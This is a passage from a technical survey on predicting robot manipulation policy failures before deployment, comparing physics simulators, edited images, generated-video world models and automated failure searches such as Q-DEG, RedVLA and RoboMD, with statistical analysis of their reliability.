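The test also covered only four conditions. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every Pearson correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so a correlation of 0.86 or higher would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A random ordering would put the two toys first, the cloths next and the new objects last one time in 12. The result is encouraging, but the test of RoboART covered two policies and three times as many conditions.

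The four categories are broad, too. The study combines the three cloth colours, so its ranking doesn't show whether red or blue cloth is worse. The study also leaves out lighting, camera pose and table height. An image editor could turn the first frame blue, and the video model might keep it blue, but the Veo study doesn't test whether the policy would then fail as often as it does under a real blue lamp.

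Another comparison ranks the five checkpoints by how well they handle one kind of change. The predictions again correlated strongly with the hardware results, especially for the cloths and the toys. All five checkpoints did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

The videos can also help explain failures, which an anomaly score cannot. In many of the failed attempts with unfamiliar objects, Policy A moved towards a familiar object instead. For example, it went for the banana when told to put the pink brush in the bowl. A team that sees this knows to record demonstrations in which the robot must choose an unfamiliar object over a familiar one within reach.

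The study reports that the video model struggles with contact, particularly with small objects, and that an extra object sometimes appears from nowhere while the gripper is working. These faults probably make the predicted success rates too low by causing more false failures than false successes. Since the predictions were also too low in unchanged scenes, a red team could apply the corrections given earlier for physics simulators. Those corrections assume that the video model underestimates success equally in changed and unchanged scenes. That may not hold when an object is new to the policy, because it may be new to the video model as well.

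### Looking for unsafe behaviour

Generated video is especially attractive for scenes that would be dangerous to set up. The Veo team generated pairs of images and requests for a robot at a table, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, discard pairs that did not meet three requirements. The scene had to contain something hazardous to handle, such as a knife or a full glass. The danger had to be apparent only from the image and the request together. Finally, either there had to be some ambiguity about which object the person meant, where to put it or how to hold it, or someone had to be close enough for a wrong movement to injure them.

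These requirements exclude requests such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device. A separate safety filter could refuse that request before the robot moved, so there is no need to simulate the policy.

In one of the resulting videos, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop as instructed without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team then recreated the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

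Both cases depend mainly on where the policy steers the arm, which a video model can show fairly well. Predicting them did not require an accurate estimate of how hard the gripper would press on the hand or whether the screen would crack. A hazard that depends on force, such as crushing a thin plastic cup, would be a harder test.

Reproducing some of the predicted failures on the real robot shows that the method can find real hazards, but not how many it misses. Suppose a team generates 200 scenes, sees unsafe behaviour in 20 of the videos, recreates five of those scenes on the robot and confirms all five. The team has not checked the 180 scenes that looked safe. If the real robot would behave unsafely in 30 of them, the method has found at most 20 of 50 hazards.

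To estimate the number of misses, the team would have to recreate a random sample of the apparently safe scenes, again with props. The Veo study reports examples of unsafe behaviour but no miss rate, and one can't be inferred from the study's success in predicting task performance, as the *MANIGUARD* results showed. A random sample would also leave out hazards that the scene generator never proposed.

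### Making the video follow the robot

An eight-second video is too short for many tasks, and longer videos are difficult to generate accurately because each generated frame becomes an input for the next. If a tin is mistakenly shifted slightly between frames, the policy responds to the shifted tin, and the error can grow until the video shows the wrong outcome.

The usual way of training a video model makes this worse. The model learns to continue from real recorded frames, but in a simulated attempt it has to continue from its own imperfect ones. Jeon and colleagues tried earlier methods that train the model on frames it has generated, using recordings of a robot pushing objects. The videos looked plausible but followed the commands less well, because the recorded commands no longer fitted the generated scene. Their own method takes one step of noise removal from the recorded frames, so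 the model trains on slightly imperfect images. It sometimes skips even that step to keep the training tied to what really happened.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) compared a wider range of designs. One test measured how closely the arm in the video followed its recorded path, with higher scores being better. A model that received no commands scored 0.158. Adding the commands through a mechanism normally used for text raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the commands as an image lined up with the camera view, and feeding that image in beside the video, raised it to 0.353.

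They also tested memory over 40 seconds of video. Without memory, some models lost track of the viewpoint or changed one object into another. To fix this, they kept the first frame permanently available, along with compressed records of what had happened since. In the last eight seconds, this raised one model's similarity to the real recording from 13.4 to 17.4 decibels on a standard pixel-by-pixel measure.

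A generated video can look good and still predict the wrong outcome. Ma and colleagues had people judge whether generated attempts matched the outcomes of real ones, then compared those judgements with automatic measures of video quality. Background consistency correlated negatively with the human scores (−0.45). A video in which nothing moves, for example, has a perfectly consistent background but is useless for evaluating a policy.

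For red teaming, the model also has to depict failures correctly, and most robot recordings show successes. Tu and colleagues compared their model, HF-WM, with six others on 100 successful and 100 failed real attempts. They estimated the robot's movements from each generated video and measured how far these were from the commands. For the best of the other models, the error rose from 0.445 on successful attempts to 0.712 on failed ones. HF-WM's error barely changed, from 0.328 to 0.336. (The successful attempts came from a public dataset and the failed ones from separate robot runs, so differences between the scenes may account for part of the gap.)

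Tu and colleagues trained HF-WM to predict failures without using recordings of failed attempts. They took successful attempts and altered the commands, for instance by making the gripper open too early. The model generated several videos for each altered set of commands, and training rewarded those in which the arm followed the commands and objects behaved plausibly. In one example, the model's video showed a cup staying in the air after the gripper released it before this training, and falling afterward.

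The video model must also be accurate under changed conditions that the policy's training data don't cover, and the robot recordings used to train the video model may not cover them either. General video could help because it shows far more kinds of objects, surfaces and lighting than any robot laboratory contains. Ma and colleagues recommend adding it to the training data for this reason, and report that it raised their model's average score on seven measures of video quality.

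However, nearly all of the gain came from one measure of how stable the image looks from frame to frame, and in the paper's own analysis this measure correlated negatively with correct outcomes. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612. The recommendation may still be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Closed loop, replay and three systems from 2026

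The Veo study ran the policy in closed loop, so the policy chose every action after the first chunk in response to generated images. A simpler test is to feed the video model M commands a₁, a₂, … recorded from the real robot, without running the policy π, and check whether the video shows the right outcome.

Replay is useful for checking the video model, but it can't serve as predictive red teaming, because the robot must already have run in the condition to produce the commands. It is also an easier test, because the policy in the recording was responding to real images, so errors in the generated video can't affect its commands. The commands may even reveal the result, since an arm that goes back for a second grasp has probably missed the first.

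Jeon and colleagues ran robot policies in closed loop with a video model. They trained the model on DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings, and took starting images from RoboArena. Eight policies made 4,186 simulated attempts of 30 seconds each, and their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard.

Jeon and colleagues also edited 175 starting images to show eight settings, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room, and kept 746 of the 1,400 possible edits after checking them by hand. The correlation with the leaderboard was still 0.970, which they take as a sign that the method could evaluate policies before deployment in such places.

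That conclusion goes too far. The leaderboard comes from trials in ordinary surroundings, and no robot attempted the tasks in a mine tunnel. A high correlation means the policies kept roughly the same order after the edits. They would also keep that order if every policy did far worse in the tunnel, or if the video model failed to reproduce whatever makes a tunnel difficult.

Tu and colleagues tested HF-WM against RoboArena by replay. For each of six policies, they used the same 90 sessions and gave the model the first image and the policy's recorded commands. The predicted success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, an MMRV of 0.002 and a mean absolute error of 2.4 percentage points. Few of the other methods predict absolute success rates this closely, but the test doesn't show how large the error would be if the policy had to act on HF-WM's own images.

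GigaWorld-1 ran in closed loop, and its predictions were also checked against a real robot. Ma and colleagues compared it with three other video models on four tasks, including folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a container. Its predicted success rates were closest to the real ones, and two of the other models tended to overestimate success. Not all video models underestimate success as Veo did, so a correction worked out for one model should not be applied to another.

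GigaWorld-1's headline result is a 14.9% improvement over a strong open model in the average of six measures of video quality. The paper calls this a gain in "evaluator alignment", but it doesn't mean that predictions of success became 14.9% more accurate.

| System | How the policy ran | Reference | Main comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo, in the Veo study | Closed loop | Real robot | 4 kinds of change for one policy | Pearson 0.86, MMRV 0.06 |
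| RoboWorld, by Jeon and colleagues | Closed loop | Real-world leaderboard | 8 policies | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |
| GigaWorld-1, by Ma and colleagues | Closed loop | Real robot | 4 tasks and their stages | Closer to real success rates than three other video models |
| HF-WM, by Tu and colleagues | Replay of recorded commands | Real robot | 6 policies | Pearson 0.983, MMRV 0.002 |

Some other tests, such as the block-pushing comparison in *Beckmann World Models*, use a simulator as the reference. Agreement in these tests shows that one simulation can reproduce another, but the reference simulator may have its own sim-to-real gap.

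Only the Veo row compares changed conditions for a single policy against hardware. The higher correlations for RoboWorld and HF-WM come from comparing policies.

### Errors by automated judges

People scored the Veo videos, but that would be too slow for thousands of attempts, so the newer systems use vision-language models to judge whether the policy succeeded. This adds another source of error, because the model can misjudge a video that may itself be faulty.

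For example, a policy may grasp the right tin and carry it to the box, but then the tin vanishes from the video. A judge limited to "success" and "failure" would count this as the policy's failure. Jeon and colleagues therefore have the judge, GPT-4o, score each attempt from 0 to 5, with partial credit for progress made before the video went wrong. GPT-4o judges progress from the two fixed cameras and uses the wrist camera, where video faults are most common, only to spot those faults.

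Both choices improved the ranking. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922 with plain success rates, and to 0.862 when the judge also used the wrist view to decide on success. With eight policies, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation by about 0.024, so the drop from 0.970 to 0.922 is equivalent to roughly two such swaps.

Partial credit is less useful to a red team that needs a success rate. An attempt can score 4 because the policy nearly succeeded or because the video broke down after the robot touched the target, and in neither case does the score give the probability of success. When Jeon and colleagues used success rates instead of partial credit, the Pearson correlation with the leaderboard fell from 0.989 to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it was 0.876.

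A judge's mistakes also affect some conditions more than others. Let f be the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes and m the share of successful attempts that it marks as failures. If the real success rate in the videos is R, the judge will report on average

J = f + (1 − m − f) × R

With f = 0.10 and m = 0.05, the judge's estimate is 65% when the true success rate is 65%, but 18.5% when the true rate is 10%. The judge therefore looks accurate under normal conditions, but its estimate is nearly double the true rate in the condition where the robot usually fails.

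If the team knows f and m, it can solve the formula for R, which gives R = (J − f) / (1 − m − f). It can estimate f and m by running the judge on recordings of real attempts with known outcomes. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the generated videos, and blurred fingers or blue light could easily change those rates. A person should therefore also score a sample of videos from every condition.

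Training a judge for the purpose helps, though the headline agreement can flatter it. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on human scores of generated attempts. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave exactly the same score as people 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time. The four levels were:

- 3: right outcome, convincing video
- 2: right outcome, flawed video
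- 1: wrong outcome, convincing video
- 0: wrong outcome, badly broken video

A one-level difference between 2 and 1 reverses the judgement on whether the video reached the right outcome. The 99.2% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often the judge was right on that point. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73.

General-purpose judges seem weakest on physical contact. When Ma and colleagues asked an untrained vision-language model to rate how realistically the robot and objects interacted, its ratings correlated at −0.11 with the human scores. Such a judge could miss a tin passing through the side of a box and count the attempt as a success.

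### Choosing between the three methods

Once a video model exists for the robot, testing a new condition requires little more than an edited photograph. Nobody has to scan the scene or model the objects, and video can depict liquids, cloth and people, which are hard to build in a physics simulator. The attempts don't take much computing time either. Jeon and colleagues needed about 100 hours on one data-centre graphics processor for their 4,186 attempts, or about 86 seconds each. At that rate, testing each of the 24 single changes from the packing-station example 50 times would take about 29 hours.

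Most of the effort goes into getting the video model. Ma and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 13,000 hours of video, of which more than 9,000 showed robots. A team whose arm and cameras match a public dataset can start from an existing model, but a team with unusual equipment may have to record a lot of video first. GigaWorld-1 includes an optional step that adapts it to one workspace, using demonstrations recorded there.

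Generated video, like edited photographs, can't represent the heavier tins, because none of these models takes mass as an input. The team still needs the physics simulator for those tins.

At the packing station, it would make sense to screen the full list of visual changes with edited images first, since that method takes the fewest resources. The next step would be to generate video for conditions with poor forecasts and for those where trouble might start only after the arm moves, such as a person reaching across. Conditions on which the methods disagree are good candidates for hardware trials.

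| | Physics simulator | Edited images | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up effort | Often under an hour to scan a scene, plus work on the objects, the arm's response and physical values | Photographs from normal attempts, an image editor and access to the policy's internal values | Little for each scene, but a video model trained on many recordings from similar robots |
| Factors covered | Object position, camera pose, table height, mass and friction; new lighting is difficult in scanned scenes | Backdrops, colours, distractors and tinted light; not mass or friction | Backdrops, distractors, new objects and wording; lighting is possible but untested in the Veo study; not mass or friction |
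| Output | Simulated attempts, with a success rate and measured contacts | An anomaly rate, converted into a predicted success rate | Videos of whole attempts, with a success rate once a person or model has scored them |
| Evidence against hardware for ranking conditions | SIMPLER: 5 factors and 2 related policies, with the most harmful factors matching | RoboART: 12 conditions and 2 policies, with Spearman correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 | Veo: 4 kinds of change and 1 policy, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and success rates too low |

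## Searching for the conditions that break a policy

Suppose the team at the packing station has tested its 24 single changes in simulation and the policy handled nearly all of them. The policy may still fail at settings the team didn't test. For example, glare from the steel bench might hide the edge of a tin only when the lamp is in a certain fifth of its possible positions and the tin is in a certain tenth of the bench area. These failures would occur in 2% of the combinations of lamp and tin positions, and a list with one ordinary and one extreme setting per factor could easily miss them all.

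Making the list finer soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows quickly. A fixed list is also the same for every policy, but the results for π0 and UniVLA showed that different policies have different weak points.

An automated search runs the policy in a simulated condition, scores the outcome, and uses the scores so far to propose new conditions to test. Its designers have to decide what the search can vary, which outcomes earn a high score, and how it picks the next condition. Embodied Red Teaming, for instance, varies only the wording of the instruction, while the four methods described here keep the instruction fixed and change the scene.

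### How the next condition is chosen

The simplest of the four methods keeps the cases where the policy does worst and changes them slightly. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find object shapes that a policy can't handle. The search moves some points on the object's surface, called handles, and keeps others, called anchors, fixed. Software then bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit. A person picks the handles, or GPT-4o chooses them from numbered points on four pictures of the object.

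Each round starts with ten versions of the object. The search shifts a random half of the handles on each version, runs the policy on all ten, and fills the next round with copies of the versions that had the lowest success rates. It stops after ten rounds, which take half an hour to four hours on one consumer graphics card. The search needs only the success rates, so it works on any policy.

A search can be faster if it also uses the path the arm took. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one hazard to a scene, such as a knife or a wine bottle, and look for unsafe behaviour instead of task failure. Each scene has a target violation, such as the robot gripping the knife, knocking a plate repeatedly, or putting a book on a stove that it has already switched on.

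People first place the hazard where the arm travels or grips during normal attempts. If the policy avoids the violation, the search moves the hazard from its position p_k towards x*, the nearest point on the gripper's latest path:

p_{k+1} = p_k + α (x* − p_k) / ‖x* − p_k‖

The step α is 1 cm, so a bottle 4 cm from the path reaches it in four steps if the path stays the same. The software halves the step whenever the move would make objects overlap or the scene collapse. For violations that involve gripping, x* is the nearest place where the gripper closed. The search stops at the first violation or after ten rounds.

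*RoboMD*, by Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), avoids running the policy during the main search. It starts with attempts whose outcomes are known. A network converts the image and a short description of each attempt into a list of 512 numbers, and is trained to place attempts with the same outcome close together and successes far from failures. A search agent then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to pick points in this 512-dimensional space. The software treats each point as having the same outcome as the nearest known attempt. The agent receives a reward for picking failures, which shrinks with distance from the known attempts, and a penalty for repeating picks.

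After training, the agent's preferences provide a ranking of conditions by how likely the policy is to fail, including conditions with no known attempts. Each step of the search is nearly free, but the result is a forecast from old outcomes, and somebody still has to test it. (A simpler version works from a fixed list of changes, applies them one after another in the simulator and runs the policy.)

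Sagar and colleagues also offer a proof that such a search can locate the boundary between success and failure in a limited number of trials. The proof assumes that each trial gives information about the true outcome under the conditions tested, and that the reward includes a measure of uncertainty. The main search uses the outcome of the nearest known attempt instead, and its reward doesn't include uncertainty, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it.

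All three methods may keep finding variations on one failure. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-DEG, a method designed to prevent this. Q-DEG varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects and the lamp, the position and angle of the camera, and the colours of the table and its reflections. An optimiser called CMA-ES draws eight conditions at a time from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the highest-scoring conditions.

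The scores depend on an archive, a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Q-DEG takes the policy's embedding at the start of an attempt, reduces it to two numbers, and uses them to assign the condition to a cell. Scenes that the policy's network responds to in much the same way therefore share a cell. A condition with failure rate P scores P − t, where t is a threshold for its cell. The threshold starts at 0, and each new condition in the cell updates it:

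t ← 0.9 t + 0.1 max(P, t)

If the policy fails three times out of four under the first condition tried in an empty cell, that condition scores 0.75 and raises the cell's threshold to 0.075. After ten such conditions in the same cell, the threshold is 0.49, and an eleventh scores only 0.26. A condition in an empty cell now scores higher even if the policy fails there only half the time, so the optimiser turns to other cells. When it stops making progress, it restarts from the worst condition in one of the occupied cells.

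The two numbers preserve only about half of the variation in the embedding. Failures that differ in the other half can end up in the same cell, and the search will then treat them as one kind.

### Comparing the searches with random trials

A search is worth building only if it finds more than random changes would. Goel and colleagues tested this on the grasping policy Contact-GraspNet with 22 household objects. They recorded the largest relative drop in success for each object and averaged the results.

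| Choice of handles | Random changes | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| By GPT-4o | 65.1% | 76.3% |

Random changes to random handles caused most of the loss. The full method added 13 points and reached a 50% loss sooner. GPT-4o was less useful for unusual parts such as USB plugs. For these, the team lets a person choose the handles. For a policy that inserts a plug using only position readings, choosing the handles by hand raised the loss from 67% to 74%.

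Q-DEG and three other search methods each used 3,200 simulated attempts, four in each of 800 conditions. One of the three sampled evenly across the whole range of settings, and most of its conditions were so extreme that the policies failed every time. It found about 179 conditions with mixed outcomes (some successes and some failures) for π0.5, about 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. The second sampled close to the normal scene and found few failures in the two stronger policies. The third used CMA-ES without an archive. For two of the policies, it found about as many mixed-outcome conditions as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few set-ups. For π0.5, Q-DEG found more mixed-outcome conditions than the third method, and they were more varied.

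*RoboMD* tested whether its agent could identify which of two conditions had led to failure. The agent was right for an average of 80.7% of pairs across three simulated tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, given five examples, was right for 54.3%, but it is a weak baseline because it was not given the hundreds of outcomes used to train the agent. The main results don't include a more informative comparison, which would be to predict each outcome from the nearest known attempt, without an agent.

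Accuracy on 21 variations that the agent had not trained on ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. On a real arm, the agent correctly ranked four objects by difficulty, but only one of them, a piece of bread, was new to it. If the other three were already in order, a random guess would place the bread correctly one time in four.

### Feasible, varied and plausible failures

To be useful, a condition must make the policy fail often while leaving the task possible, and it must be one that the robot could face in use. The failures must also differ from one another. Some of the four methods meet these requirements better than others.

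| Method | Task still possible | Failures differ | Plausible in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Red-Teaming | Anchors protect essential parts | No: it looks for the worst shape | Optional limit on bending |
| RedVLA | People check the starting scene | Variety comes from a preset list of violations | Household objects, some in odd places |
| RoboMD | No check during the main search | Penalty for repeated picks | Stays near known attempts, but some points match no possible scene |
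| Q-DEG | At least one success in four attempts | Archive based on the policy's embedding | Starts near the normal scene, but has no link to a particular site |

Q-DEG tests feasibility most directly. If all four attempts fail, it sets the failure rate to zero, so the search gains nothing from an impossible scene. It also moves objects back if a change makes the instruction false, for example if a bowl described as "next to the plate" ends up far from it.

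But the same rule discards some of the worst weaknesses. It would have scored the new table heights in the pen-holder experiment as harmless, although π0 failed every attempt at them and the task was clearly possible. Even a policy with a true success rate of 20% under a condition has a 41% chance of failing four attempts in a row. A better rule would accept a condition if any policy or scripted controller can complete the task under it, as *LIBERO-RIG* does for its fixed tests.

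Zhang and colleagues have two people check that the robot could complete each task without hitting the added hazard. They assume that this remains true when the hazard moves. In 63.6% of π0.5's attempts, the robot completed the task but committed the violation. These attempts show that the robot could complete the task, but not that it could do so safely.

Variety matters because many failures can share one cause. If fifty neighbouring lamp positions produce the same glare, they count as one discovery, and the team can fix them all with one blind. Q-DEG's archive treats failures as different if the policy responds to them differently. Zhao, Chen and colleagues measured the variety of its results with a separate vision network, which is a fairer test than reusing the measure that guided the search.

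Of the requirements, plausibility depends most on the site. Goel and colleagues let the user cap the average distance that the handles move. The cap reduced the average worst loss in the grasping test from 76.3% to 58.3%, so small changes of shape could still cause large losses. At the packing station, the team should limit the search to the lamp positions, camera shifts and object shapes that it recorded there. One of RedVLA's scenes, a knife balanced on the rim of a bowl, may be reasonable for a kitchen robot but has little relevance to one that boxes tins.

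Even within those limits, the search looks for the worst cases, so its failure rate is not an estimate of R_f, the average success rate over a changed factor. A lamp position that occurs once a year and makes the policy fail 60% of the time causes fewer failures than one that occurs every afternoon and makes it fail 10% of the time. The team needs to know how often each condition occurs before it can decide which to fix first.

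### Bad luck that looks like a weakness

Searches also pick out conditions that merely had unlucky results. Suppose a team tests 100 conditions, each with a true success rate of 0.8, and runs ten rollouts in each. The chance of five or fewer successes in one condition is

P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(10, x) 0.8ˣ 0.2¹⁰⁻ˣ ≈ 0.033, summed over x from 0 to 5

About three of the 100 conditions will therefore show a success rate of 50% or less, even though the policy is no weaker under them. The chance of at least one such result is 96%. If the team reports only the worst condition, it will almost certainly report a weakness that doesn't exist.

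Now suppose that five of the conditions are bad, with a true success rate of 0.4. On average, four of those five will show a success rate of 50% or less, and so will three of the harmless ones. The team can separate them by running 20 new rollouts in each of the seven. A harmless condition has only a 3% chance of 12 or fewer successes in those 20, while a bad one has a 98% chance. This adds about 140 rollouts to the original 1,000.

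The final estimate should exclude the original rollouts, because the condition was chosen for their poor results. If the policy succeeds in 5 of 10 original rollouts under a harmless condition and then in 16 of 20 new ones, the new rollouts give an estimated success rate of 80%, whereas pooling all 30 gives 70%.

The results for Q-DEG show this effect clearly. A condition counted as a find if the policy failed at least once and succeeded at least once in four attempts, so its recorded success rate was at most 75%. The team set aside a fifth of each method's finds and ran four new attempts in each. On the conditions found by sampling near the normal scene, the unchanged π0.5 then succeeded 77.4% of the time. Some of those finds must have been ordinary conditions in which the policy had failed by chance.

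A condition can meet this definition even if the policy usually succeeds under it. If the true success rate is 90%, the chance of seeing at least one failure and at least one success in four attempts is 34%. A team that tested 800 such conditions would count about 275 of them as failures. The number of failures found is therefore a poor measure of how fragile a policy is. In new attempts under the conditions Q-DEG found, π0.5 succeeded only 38.0% of the time, which is much better evidence of real weaknesses.

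RedVLA's main result has a similar problem because its search stops at the first violation. It reports violations in 95.5% of cases for π0.5, but each case allowed up to ten rounds. When Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 once more in the final scenes, the violation occurred 59.3% of the time. In the starting scenes, before any search, the violation rate was 57.0% for a single attempt and 80.4% for at least one violation in five attempts. For this policy, most of the 95.5% comes from skilful initial placement and repeated attempts rather than from moving the hazard. The search helped more with some other policies, and across all six it raised the single-attempt rate by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The 59.3% rate is the better figure to use for π0.5, and it is still alarming when the violations include gripping a knife or knocking over a bottle.

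Geometric Red-Teaming also reports the worst result for each object, but with 64 grasping attempts per shape. If the policy succeeded 80% of the time on all 100 shapes, the worst would typically score about 67% by chance, a relative loss of one sixth. Chance therefore can't explain an average loss of 76.3%. It can matter for individual objects, though, because an object needed a normal success rate of only 25% to be included in the test. At that rate, the worst of 100 equally easy shapes would typically score about 12%, which is roughly the 50% relative loss that Goel and colleagues call catastrophic.

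### Failures that exist only in the simulator

Fresh rollouts in the same simulator correct for chance failures but not for the simulator's errors. The simulator can overestimate or underestimate the real failure rate in each condition, so a search for the highest simulated rate favours conditions where it overestimates.

Suppose a fault in the simulator's contact calculation lets thin edges slip through the gripper's fingers. The fault affects 1% of possible shapes, and on those shapes a policy that really succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 10% of the time. A list of 24 random shapes has a 21% chance of including at least one affected shape. A search that tries 100 shapes is more likely to find one, and it then fills the next round with copies. The final report may list only thin-edged objects that the real robot can pick up easily.

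The same thing can happen with any simulator. In a scanned scene, the search may find a lamp position where the shadows in the photographs don't match the new light. In generated video, it may find objects that tend to vanish when the gripper closes. RoboMD's agent can exploit errors in the learned map of outcomes, because a point may lie near a known failure without resembling it in any way that matters to the policy.

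A second simulator can expose many of these faults if it calculates contact or renders images differently. The team should first confirm that the policy has a similar success rate in both simulators under normal conditions, then test the worst conditions found in the first simulator in the second. If each simulator wrongly predicts failure in 5% of harmless conditions, and the errors are independent, only 0.25% of harmless conditions will fail in both. In practice the errors overlap, because the two simulators often share scanned shapes and guessed friction values.

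A team with only one simulator can still check a failure by changing the simulator's settings. If the failure disappears when the time step is halved, it probably comes from numerical error. A failure that disappears after a small change in friction may be real, but the team has to measure the actual friction before relying on the result.

Hardware trials directly test the conditions that a search finds. Goel and colleagues printed two plug shapes that their search had found and tried each one 40 times on a real arm with the insertion policy that relies on position readings.

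| Plug | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96% | 90% |
| First bent shape | 25% | 22.5% |
| Second bent shape | 45% | 55% |

Both failures also occurred in physical trials, at rates close to the simulated ones. For Contact-GraspNet, the team printed a bent mustard bottle and a bent screwdriver. Success fell from 80% to 30% for the bottle and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver, with 20 trials per shape.

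These are the strongest hardware results for any of the four methods, though they cover only four shapes. The team also simplified the plug shapes before printing them, partly to match the simplified versions in the simulator. The trials therefore confirm the contact calculation for the simplified shapes, but don't test whether the original bent shapes would have behaved the same way.

Zhang and colleagues ran π0 and π0.5 on a real arm with a knife on the target object or cups along the arm's path. Violations occurred in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. They don't say that the search chose those positions, so the trials are stronger evidence that such hazards are dangerous than that the search is useful. Zhao, Chen and colleagues used their real arm to test retrained policies, but not to test the lamp and camera positions that Q-DEG had found. There is still little evidence,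 therefore, that the worst changes in appearance found by a search also cause failures on a real robot.

### Retraining on what the search found

The conditions that cause failures can also be used to retrain the policy. Goel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to retrain the insertion policies on the bent plugs together with the normal one. Q-DEG instead saves the policy's shortest successful attempt from each condition where it sometimes fails, then trains the policy to imitate these attempts along with a tenth of its original training data. Nobody has to record new demonstrations, which is another reason Q-DEG ignores conditions with no successes.

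The table gives success rates in simulation before and after retraining. "Position readings" and "3D points" refer to the two insertion policies. The second also receives the plug's shape as a set of points from depth cameras.

| Policy | On the failures found | Under normal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Position readings, first bent plug | 25.0% to 87.8% | 96% to 87.5% |
| Position readings, second bent plug | 45.0% to 93.8% | 96% to 96.0% |
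| 3D points, five bent plugs | 31.3% to 81.3% | 86% to 87.3% |
| π0-FAST with Q-DEG | 54.8% to 56.1% | 96.8% to 89.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with Q-DEG | 47.2% to 69.1% | 96.2% to 93.8% |
| π0.5 with Q-DEG | 38.0% to 81.8% | 98.4% to 95.6% |

The gains on the bent plugs carried over to the real arm, where the retrained policies succeeded in 90% of trials with one shape and 82.5% with the other. These successes also prove that both plugs could fit the socket. Goel and colleagues say that retraining preserved performance on the normal plug, but one policy lost 8.5 points on it in simulation.

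The Q-DEG results are a harder test, because the retrained policies had not trained on the particular conditions in the table. π0.5 improved greatly, while π0-FAST gained almost nothing and lost 7 points under normal conditions. Averaged over normal conditions and all three sets of finds, the Q-DEG version of π0.5 reached 80.9%, barely ahead of the 79.1% from CMA-ES without an archive. The archive made more difference for OpenVLA-OFT, which reached 79.2% with it and 64.8% without it.

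Zhao, Chen and colleagues also retrained π0.5 for two bowl-grasping tasks, using only simulated data, and ran 20 real trials per task. The version trained on Q-DEG's data steered the gripper to the correct bowl more consistently than the original or the versions trained on data from the other searches. A trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the bowl's rim, whether or not the robot lifted the bowl.

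Training on the failures RoboMD chose raised the accuracy of a simulated lifting policy from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training on a larger set of failures, 9.0 gigabytes instead of 1.3, raised it to only 85.5%. Sagar and colleagues describe the larger set as all known failures in one place and as randomly selected ones in another, so it is unclear what the comparison shows beyond the benefit of choosing training data carefully.

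Zhang and colleagues left the policy unchanged and used their data to train a runtime monitor for π0. It reduced violations from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two new ones. It also stopped some harmless attempts, which lowered normal task success by 4 and 10 points.

A retrained policy can score well on the old failures and still have the same weakness. A policy retrained on one bent plug may fail on another that is bent slightly differently, and retraining may create new weak points elsewhere. The team should run the whole search again on the retrained policy, with the same budget, and use fresh rollouts to compare the worst conditions found by each search.

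## Where simulated and real failures differ

Repeating the search on a retrained policy is useful only if the simulator's failures resemble the robot's. Even a simulator that ranks policies well can mislead the team at the packing station. It may show the gripper lifting a tin that the real gripper would miss, or fail to show the drop in success when someone turns a tin slightly. It may also predict the success rate correctly but give the wrong reason for failures, or predict success well but breakages badly. Most of the recent evidence on these mistakes comes from generated video.

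### A missed grasp shown as a success

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded two kinds of robot, as well as human hands, picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and moving drawers. They gave several video models the first image and the movements from each recording, then compared each generated video with what really happened. In one recording, the real gripper missed a fruit, but the generated video showed it lifting the fruit.

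The arm in these videos usually moves correctly, but the objects often don't. Duan and colleagues scored how closely each stayed to its real position, on a scale from 0 to 100. On one of the robots, a video model called Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects over the first 30 seconds. Every model they tested scored higher for the arm than for the objects. A team that checks only whether the simulated arm follows its commands will miss most of these errors.

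They also checked the end of each attempt against short statements about the real outcome, such as "the banana is on the table". On the same robot, the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 72.5 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over recordings of about two minutes. These scores can overstate a model's accuracy, because some statements concern objects the robot never touched. If the robot moves one of three fruits, a video in which nothing moves may match two of the three statements. The score also doesn't separate invented successes from invented failures.

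The judge, a vision-language model called GPT-5.5, also makes mistakes. Duan and colleagues tested it on 40 attempts by replacing each final image with the one from the previous attempt, which showed a different state. If every swapped image contradicted its statement, a perfect judge would have lowered the score to zero. The score fell by 67.9% on average, so the judge may have accepted about a third of the wrong outcomes.

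Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, looked for impossible interactions. They altered recorded movements so that the arm ended up somewhere else, which gave them 160 tests across 54 tasks. Three people then judged by majority vote whether each generated video contained faults, such as an object rising with a gripper that had missed it.

| Video model | Videos with an implausible interaction, out of 160 |
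|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 87 (54.4%) |
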